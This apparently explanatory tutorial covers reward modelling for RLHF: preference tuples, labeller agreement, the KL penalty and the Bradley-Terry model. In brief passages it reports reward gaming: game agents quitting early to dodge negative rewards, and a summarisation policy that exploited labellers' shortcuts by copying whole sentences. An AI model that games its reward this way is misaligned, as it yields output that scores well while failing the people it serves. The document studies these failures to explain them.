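# Reward modelling from pairwise comparisons of language model responses, with each response treated as a single action

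## Background: learning a reward from comparisons

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which should be higher the more people would like the response. Developers fit it to human judgements of which of two responses is better, then use its scores to train a language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano and colleagues used it in 2017 to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari games, and a team at OpenAI applied it to pretrained language models in 2019. It became widely known with the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022.

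### A language model as a policy

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the prompt and everything written so far, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 of them in GPT-2, the model that the OpenAI team used in 2019). A sampling procedure draws one token, adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. The probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

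$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $y_t$ its $t$-th token and $T$ its length in tokens. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the response consists of "Canberra", a full stop and an end marker, with probabilities 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8. The response has probability 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.43. Long responses have tiny probabilities even when every token is likely. For example, a response of a hundred tokens, each with probability 0.9, has probability of about 0.00003. Practitioners therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

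In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) treats a pretrained language model as a policy. The prompt $x$ is the situation, the response $y$ is the action, and the policy is the distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses. Training moves probability from worse responses to better ones.

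### Why people compare responses and do not grade them

Training a language model to give better responses requires some measure of "better". A few lines of code can check the answer to an arithmetic problem, but nobody knows how to write code that judges a summary, a letter of condolence or career advice. Earlier researchers used formulas such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the word sequences that a text shares with a human-written reference. A good summary that uses different words from the reference scores badly on these formulas, and a poor one can score well by using the same phrases. Training also amplifies any errors in a hand-written reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions game-playing agents that left a game early to avoid negative rewards.

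People can often recognise a good answer without being able to define one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) notes that telling a good answer from a bad one is also far easier than writing a good one. In their main experiments, Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to pick the best of four responses. They had tried absolute scores early on, but reported in a footnote that people found it hard to make fine-grained distinctions consistently.

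The same footnote adds that comparisons were almost as useful as numbers in synthetic tests. In one of the paper's experiments, the team treated the output of a classifier of Amazon reviews as the true reward and simulated a labeller who always chose the most positive continuation. Training the policy with a reward model learned only from 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices worked nearly as well as training it with the classifier itself. Real labellers are less reliable than this simulated one. On four-way choices about sentiment and about summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers agreed with each other only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

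Later work has measured how differently annotators use rating scales. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgement, annotators' average scores on a five-point scale ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of scores they placed at the two extremes ranged from 10% to 81%. A 4 from a generous annotator therefore does not mean the same as a 4 from a severe one. Comparisons remove much of this problem because an annotator's severity applies to both items equally. Even so, comparisons improved agreement only moderately in this study, where the rank correlation between individual annotators and the group consensus ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 with comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 with ratings. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also reports that comparisons made labelling faster and more consistent, but it had only eight participants.

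The difference can be larger when language models are the judges. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) had two models assess candidate advice. Their verdicts correlated at 0.71 when they compared each candidate with a reference reply, and at 0.36 when they scored texts separately.

Comparisons have drawbacks too. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that they magnify small differences that often do not matter, such as tone or style, and that they can produce circular preferences, with A over B, B over C and C over A. They also do not record absolute quality. Lambert notes that both responses may be wrong, with the chosen one only less wrong than the other.

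### The three stages

Most later work on RLHF starts from the version in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models. This version has three stages.

Supervised fine-tuning comes first. A pretrained model continues text, so it may continue a question with something other than an answer. The team hired about 40 contractors to write examples of the desired behaviour, then trained GPT-3 to predict these demonstrations token by token. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.

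Labellers then ranked four to nine model responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. To build the reward model, the team took a fine-tuned language model and replaced its final layer, which produces token probabilities, with one that outputs a single score. They trained this network to predict the labellers' choices, assuming the Bradley-Terry model, which converts the difference between two responses' scores into the probability that a labeller prefers one to the other.

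In the third stage, policy training, the fine-tuned model writes a response to a prompt from a further set of about 31,000, and the reward model scores it. A reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then raises the probability of responses that scored better than expected and lowers that of the others, while limiting how much each update can change the model. These prompts have no human labels, and the practical reason for using a reward model is that it can score many more responses than people can. Ziegler and colleagues used 2 million responses in policy training, but had 60,000 human judgements for summarisation. Developers can also repeat the second and third stages, collecting new comparisons on the improved policy's responses.

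The results established the method's reputation. Labellers preferred the responses of the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full-size GPT-3. Labellers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, so the models had learned more than the tastes of the people who trained them.

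### The training objective

Policy training does not maximise the score alone. It maximises the score minus a penalty for moving away from the model where training began:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ r(x, y) - \beta\, \ell \right], \qquad \ell = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over prompts $x$ from a dataset $D$ and responses $y$ that the current policy $\pi$ writes for them. The reward model's score is $r(x, y)$. The reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the starting model, which for Ouyang and colleagues was the supervised fine-tuned model. The fraction compares how likely the response is under the two policies, and the constant $\beta$ sets how strongly a difference is penalized.

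Suppose the reference policy gives a response a probability of one in a million and the new policy has raised it to one in a thousand. The ratio is 1,000 and its natural logarithm is about 6.9, so with $\beta$ at 0.1 the penalty lowers the response's score by 0.69. If a response has become less likely, the logarithm is negative and the penalty raises the score slightly. The penalty is called the KL penalty because the average of this logarithm over the new policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the penalty can be split into a sum with one term per token, and Ouyang and colleagues applied it at each token.

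Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy's output varied and close to the kind of text for which the reward model's scores are valid. The reward model learned from responses that earlier models wrote, so its score for a very different response is an extrapolation. In their style tasks, the penalty also helped define the task, because labellers judged only the style and the team relied on the reference policy to keep the text coherent and on topic. Ouyang and colleagues used the penalty to counter overoptimisation, which means raising the learned score so far that true quality falls. Their full objective also includes a term, weighted by a constant $\gamma$, that rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary pretraining text well. They added this term because RLHF had made the model worse at some standard language tasks.

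### Where the score comes from in 2026

Any procedure that returns a number for a prompt and a response can supply $r$, and developers now use several. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two others alongside RLHF. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the response, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution. With rubric rewards, a language model judges the response against written criteria, and the results are combined into one number. A learned score may be unnecessary when automatic checks cover every prompt. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives this reason for not training a reward model, along with a concern that the reward model's noise could overwhelm the training signal.

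Learned preference scores are still used where no such check exists, especially for general helpfulness and style. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes combining a reward model fitted only to human preference data with rubric-based judges and programs that check constraints such as a word limit. In one audit, the reward model gave at least 3 on a scale of 1 to 5 to 87.8% of the responses that broke the team's safety policy. The team therefore uses a separate safety judge, and a response that fails it gets the minimum reward, however good it is otherwise.

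Some developers now use reward models that generate text. Microsoft AI's produces its scores as text tokens, and NVIDIA's Nemotron models learn from a "generative" reward model, a language model that reasons in writing about the responses before it scores them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites evidence that such models generalise better than Bradley-Terry ones, which makes it harder for a policy to exploit their errors. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) keeps this approach and adds newly collected preference data. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the older design. It fits Bradley-Terry networks to 18,891 choices that 1,819 participants made between explanations, and uses the score directly as the reward.

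### One prompt, one response, one score

In all these arrangements, the score usually arrives once, for the finished response. The problem then has the form of a contextual bandit, a one-step decision problem in which an agent sees a context, takes one action and receives one reward. A waiter who recommends one dish to each new table faces a similar problem. The context is the party at the table, the action is the recommendation, and the reward is how much they enjoy the dish. The waiter learns nothing about the dishes they didn't recommend, and the recommendation doesn't affect who sits down next. The thermostat example that Lambert uses to introduce reinforcement learning in general is different, because switching the heater on now changes the temperature at the next decision.

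For a language model, the context is the prompt, the action is the whole response, and the reward is the score. Ouyang and colleagues train their model in what they call "a bandit environment", which presents a customer's prompt, takes in a response, returns a reward and ends the episode. There are far too many possible actions to list. With GPT-2's vocabulary, even the 24-token continuations in the style tasks of Ziegler and colleagues allow roughly $10^{113}$ different responses, so the policy can only ever try a tiny fraction of them and has to generalise from those.

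The model still produces its response token by token, and each token changes the probabilities of all later tokens. A single score for the finished response may not be enough to work out which tokens helped and which did harm.

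## How a prompt and two responses become a training record

Each record in a reward model's training data contains a prompt, the response someone chose and the response they rejected.

### Making one record

Suppose a developer picks the prompt "How long should I boil an egg for a soft yolk?" from a collection of user questions. The language model answers it twice, and the answers can differ because sampling is random. One answer is "Boil it for six minutes, then cool it in cold water". The other is identical except that the time is twelve minutes, which gives a hard yolk.

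A program shows a labeller both answers side by side, in random order, and the labeller picks the six-minute one. The program stores the result as a preference tuple, $(x, y_w, y_l)$, where $x$ is the question about the egg, $y_w$ (w for "winner") is the six-minute answer and $y_l$ (l for "loser") is the twelve-minute answer. If the question came partway through a conversation, $x$ would also include the earlier turns.

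The random order stops a labeller's bias towards one position from consistently favouring one kind of response, though the bias still makes the labels less reliable. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes an NVIDIA dataset in which annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. They may have favoured what they had read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses. The researchers cite much larger position biases, of 25% to 75%, for GPT-4 and Claude as judges.

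### InstructGPT's labelling task

Labelling tasks usually collect much more than the tuple. Ouyang and colleagues used about 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT's reward model. Customers had submitted 26,584 of them to earlier OpenAI models, and labellers wrote the other 6,623. The team filtered out personal information and accepted at most 200 prompts from any one user.

The roughly 40 contractors came through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a labelling company. To select them, the researchers compared candidates' judgements about which texts were sensitive and which responses were better with their own, using a rough cutoff of 75% agreement. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts.

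For each prompt, a labeller first rated each response separately from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice or failed to follow the instruction. They then ranked all the responses from best to worst. The interface encouraged ties between responses of similar quality. The team later split each ranking into pairs and dropped the ties, so the reward model learned only from which response in each pair ranked higher.

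The meaning of "better" depended on the labellers' instructions. Labellers put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but the team asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation of the models. The tuple has no field for the criterion, so tuples from the two stages would look the same.

### What the tuple leaves out

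The tuple also omits the labeller's identity, their reasons and the strength of their preference. In the egg example, the labeller had a good reason to choose as they did, since the other answer would spoil the egg. If the rejected answer had been "Boil it for six minutes, then put it in cold water", the choice would have been nearly arbitrary, but the tuple would have the same form. If the two answers had been eleven and twelve minutes, the eleven-minute one might have become $y_w$ although both were wrong.

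Many datasets record some of this information separately. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of the book on RLHF, describes two common scales for strength of preference. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so forces a choice. According to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, almost everyone still reduces these answers to chosen and rejected before training, though some training methods use the strength.

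For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues asked annotators to choose one of six grades of preference, or "Neither response is valid" if both responses were so bad that picking a winner was pointless. They offered no option for a tie because they wanted annotators to look harder at small differences. Annotators also explained each choice in writing. Three to five people judged most pairs, and the team averaged the three most similar judgements. For 22% of the pairs, the average showed no preference. The team left these out of training, which reduced the dataset to 7,118 pairs.

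*ResponseRank* (2025) uses MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons. The dataset distinguishes clear from slight preferences and includes separate judgements of helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, along with the time each annotator spent.

Some evidence suggests that the stated strength of a preference is informative. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons after three days. When they had first called a response "much better", they chose the same side again 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for "slightly better". The researchers then tested their models only on the strong preferences. Weak preferences can still be useful for training. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) asked labellers to mark their confidence on a nine-point scale. Low-confidence labels improved the reward model less than high-confidence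 ones, but leaving out the low-confidence labels made it worse.

### Whose responses to compare

In the egg example, one model wrote both answers. A developer could also compare answers from two different models, or a model's answer with a human's. The usual advice is to use responses from the model being trained or a closely related one, which practitioners call "on-policy" data. The reward model then extrapolates less when it scores that model's responses. Lambert supports this advice but notes that the evidence for it is not well documented.

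In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues compared two ways of producing responses for labelling. Their labellers chose the best of four responses, so that each reading of the prompt covered more responses. For summarisation, the team collected 60,000 labels each way. In one version, the original language model wrote all the summaries. In the other, the policy kept writing new summaries as it improved, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times on the growing set of labels.

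The paper's introduction says that labellers preferred the policy trained on fresh samples 71% of the time for Reddit posts, but its results table gives 64% for Reddit posts and 65% for news articles. Fresh samples made almost no difference in the style tasks, where labellers preferred the policy trained on them 50% and 52% of the time. The researchers warned that training runs varied considerably. Their result therefore supports using fresh samples for summarisation but doesn't establish a general rule.

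Collecting labels continuously also made quality control harder. By the time the team identified a careless labeller, it might already have trained the reward model on that person's labels. Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting labels in large batches between rounds of training, and Stiennon and colleagues did so the following year.

On-policy pairs are also harder to judge. Stiennon and colleagues found that agreement ranged from about 65%, when the least proficient labellers compared two summaries from one trained policy, to about 85%, when the most proficient compared a model's summary with a human's. Pairs from one trained policy resemble the responses that the reward model will score during policy training, but their labels are the least reliable.

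In practice, developers mix sources. Most of the responses that InstructGPT's labellers compared came from supervised models, and some came from policies trained with reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues chose sources without a systematic plan, and about 28,000 of their 64,832 comparisons were between a human-written summary and a model's. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used responses from 17 models and always paired responses from two different ones. This variety suits a public dataset, which other developers will use to train their own models.

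### How often labellers agree

Three OpenAI projects measured how often two people made the same choice.

| Source | Task | Who made the choices | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Pick the best of four | Two researchers | About 60% |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Pick the best of four | A researcher and a hired labeller | 38% (sentiment), 46% (Reddit summaries) |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Pick the better of two summaries | A researcher and a hired labeller | 77% |
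| Stiennon and colleagues | Pick the better of two summaries | Two researchers | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Rank four to nine responses | Two labellers who produced training data | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Rank four to nine responses | Two labellers who produced none | 77.3% |

The rows are not directly comparable. Two people guessing at random agree less often on four options than on two, so the 60% in the first row is stronger agreement than 60% would be on two options. The second row is also uncertain. The paper's main text gives 38% and 46% as agreement between researchers and labellers, but an appendix table lists these as agreement between pairs of labellers and gives 44% and 38% for researchers with labellers.

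The 2020 figures cover only pairs of summaries from one supervised model and exclude cases where either person had no preference. The margins of error overlap, so it is unclear whether labellers agreed with researchers more often than researchers agreed with each other. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that labellers and researchers agreed 73% of the time across the whole training set.

Their labellers had much more support than those in the 2019 project. They went through paid training, discussed difficult cases with the researchers in a chat room and received regular feedback. Before reading a Reddit post, they wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading the post. When the researchers discussed comparisons with each other, their own agreement rose to about 95%, so at least some of their original disagreement came from points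 that one person had missed or weighed differently.

For InstructGPT, the labellers who produced no training data came from the same companies but had not taken the screening test. They agreed with each other slightly more than the screened group did, so screening does not seem to explain the level of agreement.

### What noisy labels mean for a reward model

A simple calculation gives an idea of how many labels might be wrong. Assume that one response in every pair is really better, and that each labeller picks it with probability $p$, independently of the others. Two labellers agree if both are right or both are wrong:

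$$P(\text{agree}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

In Stiennon and colleagues' training data, labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time. If each labeller independently picks the better response with probability $p$, this gives a $p$ of about 0.83. Roughly one label in six would then be wrong, so even a reward model that always gave the better response the higher score would match only about 83% of the labels.

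A majority vote of three such labellers would be right about 92% of the time. The vote should match the choice of an equally reliable researcher 78% of the time, and Stiennon and colleagues measured 77%. They still usually collected one label per pair because they preferred to cover more pairs. Leaving out the labellers who agreed least with others did not improve the reward model.

The assumption that one response is better often fails. One person may reasonably want a short answer and another a full explanation. A reward model trained on their pooled choices, without data on who made each one, can only fit a compromise. Some disagreement also comes from people changing their own choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people made the same choice as they had three days earlier in only 68% of 75 comparisons, a figure that could be off by about ten percentage points either way.

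Random errors partly cancel out over thousands of records, but errors that labellers share do not, and agreement rates can't reveal them. In the summarisation tasks of Ziegler and colleagues, some labellers apparently checked accuracy by looking for sentences copied from the source, which is quick to do. The trained policy became a "smart copier" that copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% and 84% of the time, respectively. The researchers saw this as a mismatch between the quality they wanted and what the labellers rewarded.

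### Labels from specialists and users

By 2025, some developers were hiring specialists. HelpSteer3-Preference has 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Those who judged science questions needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed experience as software engineers. They could search the web but not use language models.

Wang and colleagues report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.890 for these labels. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The weighted version penalises large disagreements most. Much of this high agreement is due to filtering. For the earlier HelpSteer2-Preference, they measured 0.489 on the raw labels. Keeping only the three most similar judgements per pair, and removing pairs where even those differed widely, raised it to 0.843. Dropping pairs with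 no overall preference raised it to 0.878. Agreement among annotators who see a new pair is therefore probably much closer to the raw figure.

Users are a cheaper source, and they know what they wanted from their own prompts. ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two responses and asks which is better. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) draws on 6,858 votes by people who had asked two models, whose identities were hidden, to build a website. The paper excludes ties and, to remove careless votes, keeps only those from users who spent between one and ten minutes with the sites.

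An ordinary chat service can't easily test its users with questions whose answers it already knows. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest a way round this. They take the two responses from different models, A and B, where A is usually better, and describe a user's choices with a single number, $\eta$, for attentiveness:

$$P(\text{user chooses A}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta \left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

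Here $p$ is the share of people who would prefer A's response. If $p$ is 0.7, a fully attentive user ($\eta = 1$) chooses A 70% of the time, and a user who clicks at random ($\eta = 0$) does so 50% of the time. A user who chooses A 60% of the time over many comparisons has an estimated $\eta$ of 0.5. The service can then train only on choices by users whose $\eta$ is above some threshold. The main analysis assumes that the average of $p$ is known and is the same for every user, so a careful person with unusual tastes would look careless.

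Other researchers infer preferences from users' ordinary behaviour, which gives much weaker evidence. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that a satisfied user may not copy a response, so a missing click does not necessarily mean dissatisfaction. *WildReward* (2026) looked for feedback in users' next messages and found none stated explicitly in about 82% of them, but still produced reward models that matched or beat conventional ones. Individual users can be hard to predict. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), reward models given only the query and responses predicted users' preferences with about 55% accuracy, regardless of model size. Adding mouse movements and gaze provided more useful signals than the text alone.

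### AI judges and mixed curation

Language models now label many pairs. GPT-4 judged the responses in UltraFeedback and Nectar, two widely used datasets from 2023. Wang and colleagues object that GPT-4's mistakes limit the quality of such data, and that it favours its own responses and those of models trained to imitate it. GPT-4 scored 86.0% on RewardBench, which tests whether a judge can identify the better of two responses.

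Some recent AI labels match human choices about as often as people match each other. For *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a set of 1,331 pairs of legal answers, people rechecked 5% of the pairs without seeing the automatic labels. They agreed with those labels about 80% of the time, and with each other about as often. But the check covered fewer than 70 pairs and used detailed written criteria.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the largest project of this kind, combines human annotators and AI judges. The team gathered 40 million pairs from public datasets, and human annotators first checked a small portion under a strict protocol. The team then tested a reward model on the human-checked pairs and used a program to search the unchecked data for pairs similar to those the model got wrong. AI judges labelled these, with similar human-checked pairs in their prompts as examples.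 After eight rounds, reward models and AI judges filtered the remaining data without human help. The team trained its main models on 26 million pairs from this process.

How much the first round improved the reward model depended on how the pairs were checked. The model started with an average benchmark score of 71.0, and filtering extra data with AI judges alone added 0.1 points. In a separate test, checking by people who saw only the conversation and the two responses added 0.4 points, which may be chance, since models trained on the three sets of pairs in this test already differed by up to 0.6. The gain rose to 1.1 points when annotators also had AI-written notes on what a good answer should contain. It reached 3.2 points with the full protocol, which let annotators search the web and consult language models but required them to make the final decision themselves.

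Many of the public labels were apparently reversed. Liu and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in discarded pairs, and training on the swapped pairs improved the reward model. An experimental version that added such pairs to the 26 million averaged 88.6 across seven benchmarks, compared with 85.8 without them.

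## Turning choices into scores: the Bradley-Terry model

A preference tuple records which of two responses a labeller chose, but policy training needs a number for a single response. The Bradley-Terry model links the two by using the gap between two responses' scores to calculate the chance that a labeller prefers one to the other. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compared it to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace the model to Ernst Zermelo, who introduced it in 1929 to estimate the "playing strengths" of competitors, and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who formalised it in 1952.

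### From strengths to a loss

The model gives each response a hidden strength $s$, which is a positive number. The chance that a labeller prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ is the strength of $y_w$ divided by the total:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{s_w}{s_w + s_l}$$

If the six-minute answer to the egg question has strength 3 and the twelve-minute answer has strength 1, a labeller should pick the six-minute answer 75% of the time.

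A neural network can output negative numbers, and strengths must be positive, so the reward model's score is the logarithm of the strength: $s = e^{r}$. Substituting this and dividing the top and bottom by $e^{r(x, y_w)}$ gives

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))}} = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The probability that the labeller picks $y_w$ depends only on the gap between the scores, $\Delta = r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)$. It is 73% for a gap of 1 and 88% for a gap of 2.

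Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If the $n$ choices are independent, their joint probability is the product of $\sigma(\Delta_i)$ over all the pairs. Taking the logarithm, reversing its sign and averaging over the pairs gives a loss to minimise:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma(\Delta_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, applied to reward differences. Some papers write the loss for one pair as $\log(1 + e^{-\Delta})$, which Lambert shows is equivalent.

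### How strongly each pair moves the network

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\big(1 - \sigma(\Delta)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta r(x, y_w) - \nabla_\theta r(x, y_l)\big]$$

A training step moves the weights in the direction opposite to the gradient of the loss, which raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. The factor $1 - \sigma(\Delta)$ scales this change and equals the probability the model had given to the labeller preferring the rejected response.

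| Gap $\Delta$ | Predicted chance of the labeller's choice | Loss | Strength of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.007 |

A pair barely changes the network if the preferred response already scores 5 points higher than the other. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score gap is about 130 times as large when the preferred response scores 2 points lower.

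A single label always pushes the gap wider, but conflicting labels stop it from growing indefinitely. Suppose 100 people compare the same two responses and 73 choose the first. Those 73 labels each push the gap up with a strength of $1 - \sigma(\Delta)$, and the other 27 each push it down with a strength of $\sigma(\Delta)$. The total pushes balance when $\sigma(\Delta)$ is 0.73, which is a gap of about 1.

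### The missing zero point

Adding any function of the prompt alone to the scores leaves this loss unchanged. Let $f(x)$ be such a function, and define new scores $r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x)$. The gap between the new scores is

$$\big[r(x, y_w) + f(x)\big] - \big[r(x, y_l) + f(x)\big] = r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)$$

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so $f(x)$ cancels, which leaves the predicted probabilities and the loss unchanged.

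The comparisons therefore cannot show whether an answer about eggs that scores 4 is better than a letter of condolence that scores 1. The network may have added 5 points to every answer about eggs. It uses the same weights for all prompts, so these offsets are unlikely to be extreme, but nothing in the data corrects them.

Developers have to choose a zero point. The InstructGPT team added a constant to the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to have a mean of zero and a fixed spread. Both adjustments set the overall level but don't change the offsets between prompts. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) removes these offsets too, by requiring the scores of all possible responses to a prompt to sum to zero. This works in a proof with a short list of responses,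 but nobody can list every response a language model might write.

Comparing responses to different prompts would also fix the offsets relative to one another, because $f(x)$ would no longer cancel. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) recommends such comparisons for another reason. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so labellers should make fewer mistakes. But the paper's experiments used existing reward models as labellers, and a person may struggle to say whether a good egg recipe is better than a good letter of condolence.

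The offset does not change which policy is best. Policy training maximises the average score minus the KL penalty. Adding $f(x)$ to every score raises this objective by the average of $f(x)$ over the prompts, which is the same for every policy because the policy does not affect which prompts are used. PPO also subtracts a predicted score for the prompt from each score, which removes most of the offset if the prediction is accurate.

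Offsets matter when a developer applies one threshold to all prompts. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, describes a rule that uses the safety reward model's score as the reward whenever that score is below 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The team had to check this cutoff against labelled responses. About 89% of the responses it flagged were unsafe, and it flagged 55% of the unsafe ones.

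### What the model assumes about labellers' errors

Sun and colleagues offer one justification for the sigmoid. They assume that each response has a fixed quality, that a labeller adds a personal bias to the quality of each response, and that the labeller picks whichever response then seems better. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, the result is the Bradley-Terry model. A normal distribution instead gives the model that Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. With suitable units, the two models' predicted probabilities differ by about one percentage point at most, so the exact shape of the curve matters little.

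The more important assumption is that errors depend only on the gap between scores. Two answers about tax law may differ in quality as much as the two egg answers, but labellers will probably make more mistakes about the tax answers because they are harder to check. The model can account for this only by giving the tax answers a smaller gap in score.

Labellers also make careless mistakes, even when one response is clearly better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random:

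$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = 0.9\,\sigma(\Delta) + 0.05$$

The prediction can then never exceed 95%, which greatly reduces the damage from a wrong label. If the better response leads by 5 points and the labeller clicks the wrong one, the ordinary loss pushes the scores with a strength of 0.99, compared with about 0.11 for the adjusted loss.

In Llama 2, choices were easier to predict when labellers saw a larger difference between the responses, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. The helpfulness reward model picked the preferred response in 80.7% of cases where labellers had called it "significantly better", but in only 54.7% of cases where they had called the difference negligible or were unsure. These figures do not show whether the probabilities follow a sigmoid.

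A direct test would check whether the reward model is well calibrated, meaning that labellers pick the higher-scoring response in about 80% of the pairs where it predicts 80%. Accuracy doesn't measure calibration, because doubling every score keeps the responses in the same order but changes a 73% prediction to 88%. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) tests the calibration of Bradley-Terry reward models on RewardBench 2, where each prompt comes with four responses and a label for the correct one. This measures how well a model predicts which response is correct, which may differ from how well it predicts the share of people who would choose that response.

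### One score for people who disagree

The Bradley-Terry model treats disagreement as error around one shared quality, so its scores can mislead when labellers want different things. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer short answers and choose a short answer over a detailed one 95% of the time, while the other 40% choose the detailed answer 95% of the time. In the pooled data, the short answer wins 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 59% of comparisons, which gives it a lead of 0.36 points. A single group of nearly indifferent people would produce the same lead, but everyone here has a strong preference, equivalent to a gap of 2.9 points in one direction or the other. A policy that maximised the score would give 40% of people the kind of answer they dislike.

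One remedy is a mixture model, which fits separate scores for each group and estimates the group's size. Fang and colleagues call such models notoriously difficult to analyse. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying the groups requires rankings of at least three responses, so pairwise choices alone are not enough.

With three or more responses, pooling can also overrule a majority. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) describes five people who rank three colours. Two rank them red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Blue beats both red and green by three votes to two.

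Although 60% of people choose blue over red, the Bradley-Terry model gives red the highest score if the dataset contains equal numbers of comparisons for each pair. The fitted scores put red 0.3 points above blue and blue 1.2 points above green, so the model predicts that people choose red over blue 58% of the time. Everyone prefers red to green, which raises red's score. Without green in the data, blue would score higher than red.

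Red also wins the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a colour one point each time a voter ranks another colour below it. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. Maura-Rivero and colleagues draw on a proof by Siththaranjan and others that the Bradley-Terry model ranks options in the same order as the Borda count. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites this proof and a more favourable one, which shows that RLHF does follow the majority when a single person labels each pair. But the majority for each pair is then just that person's choice, so the result gives little assurance about the wider population.

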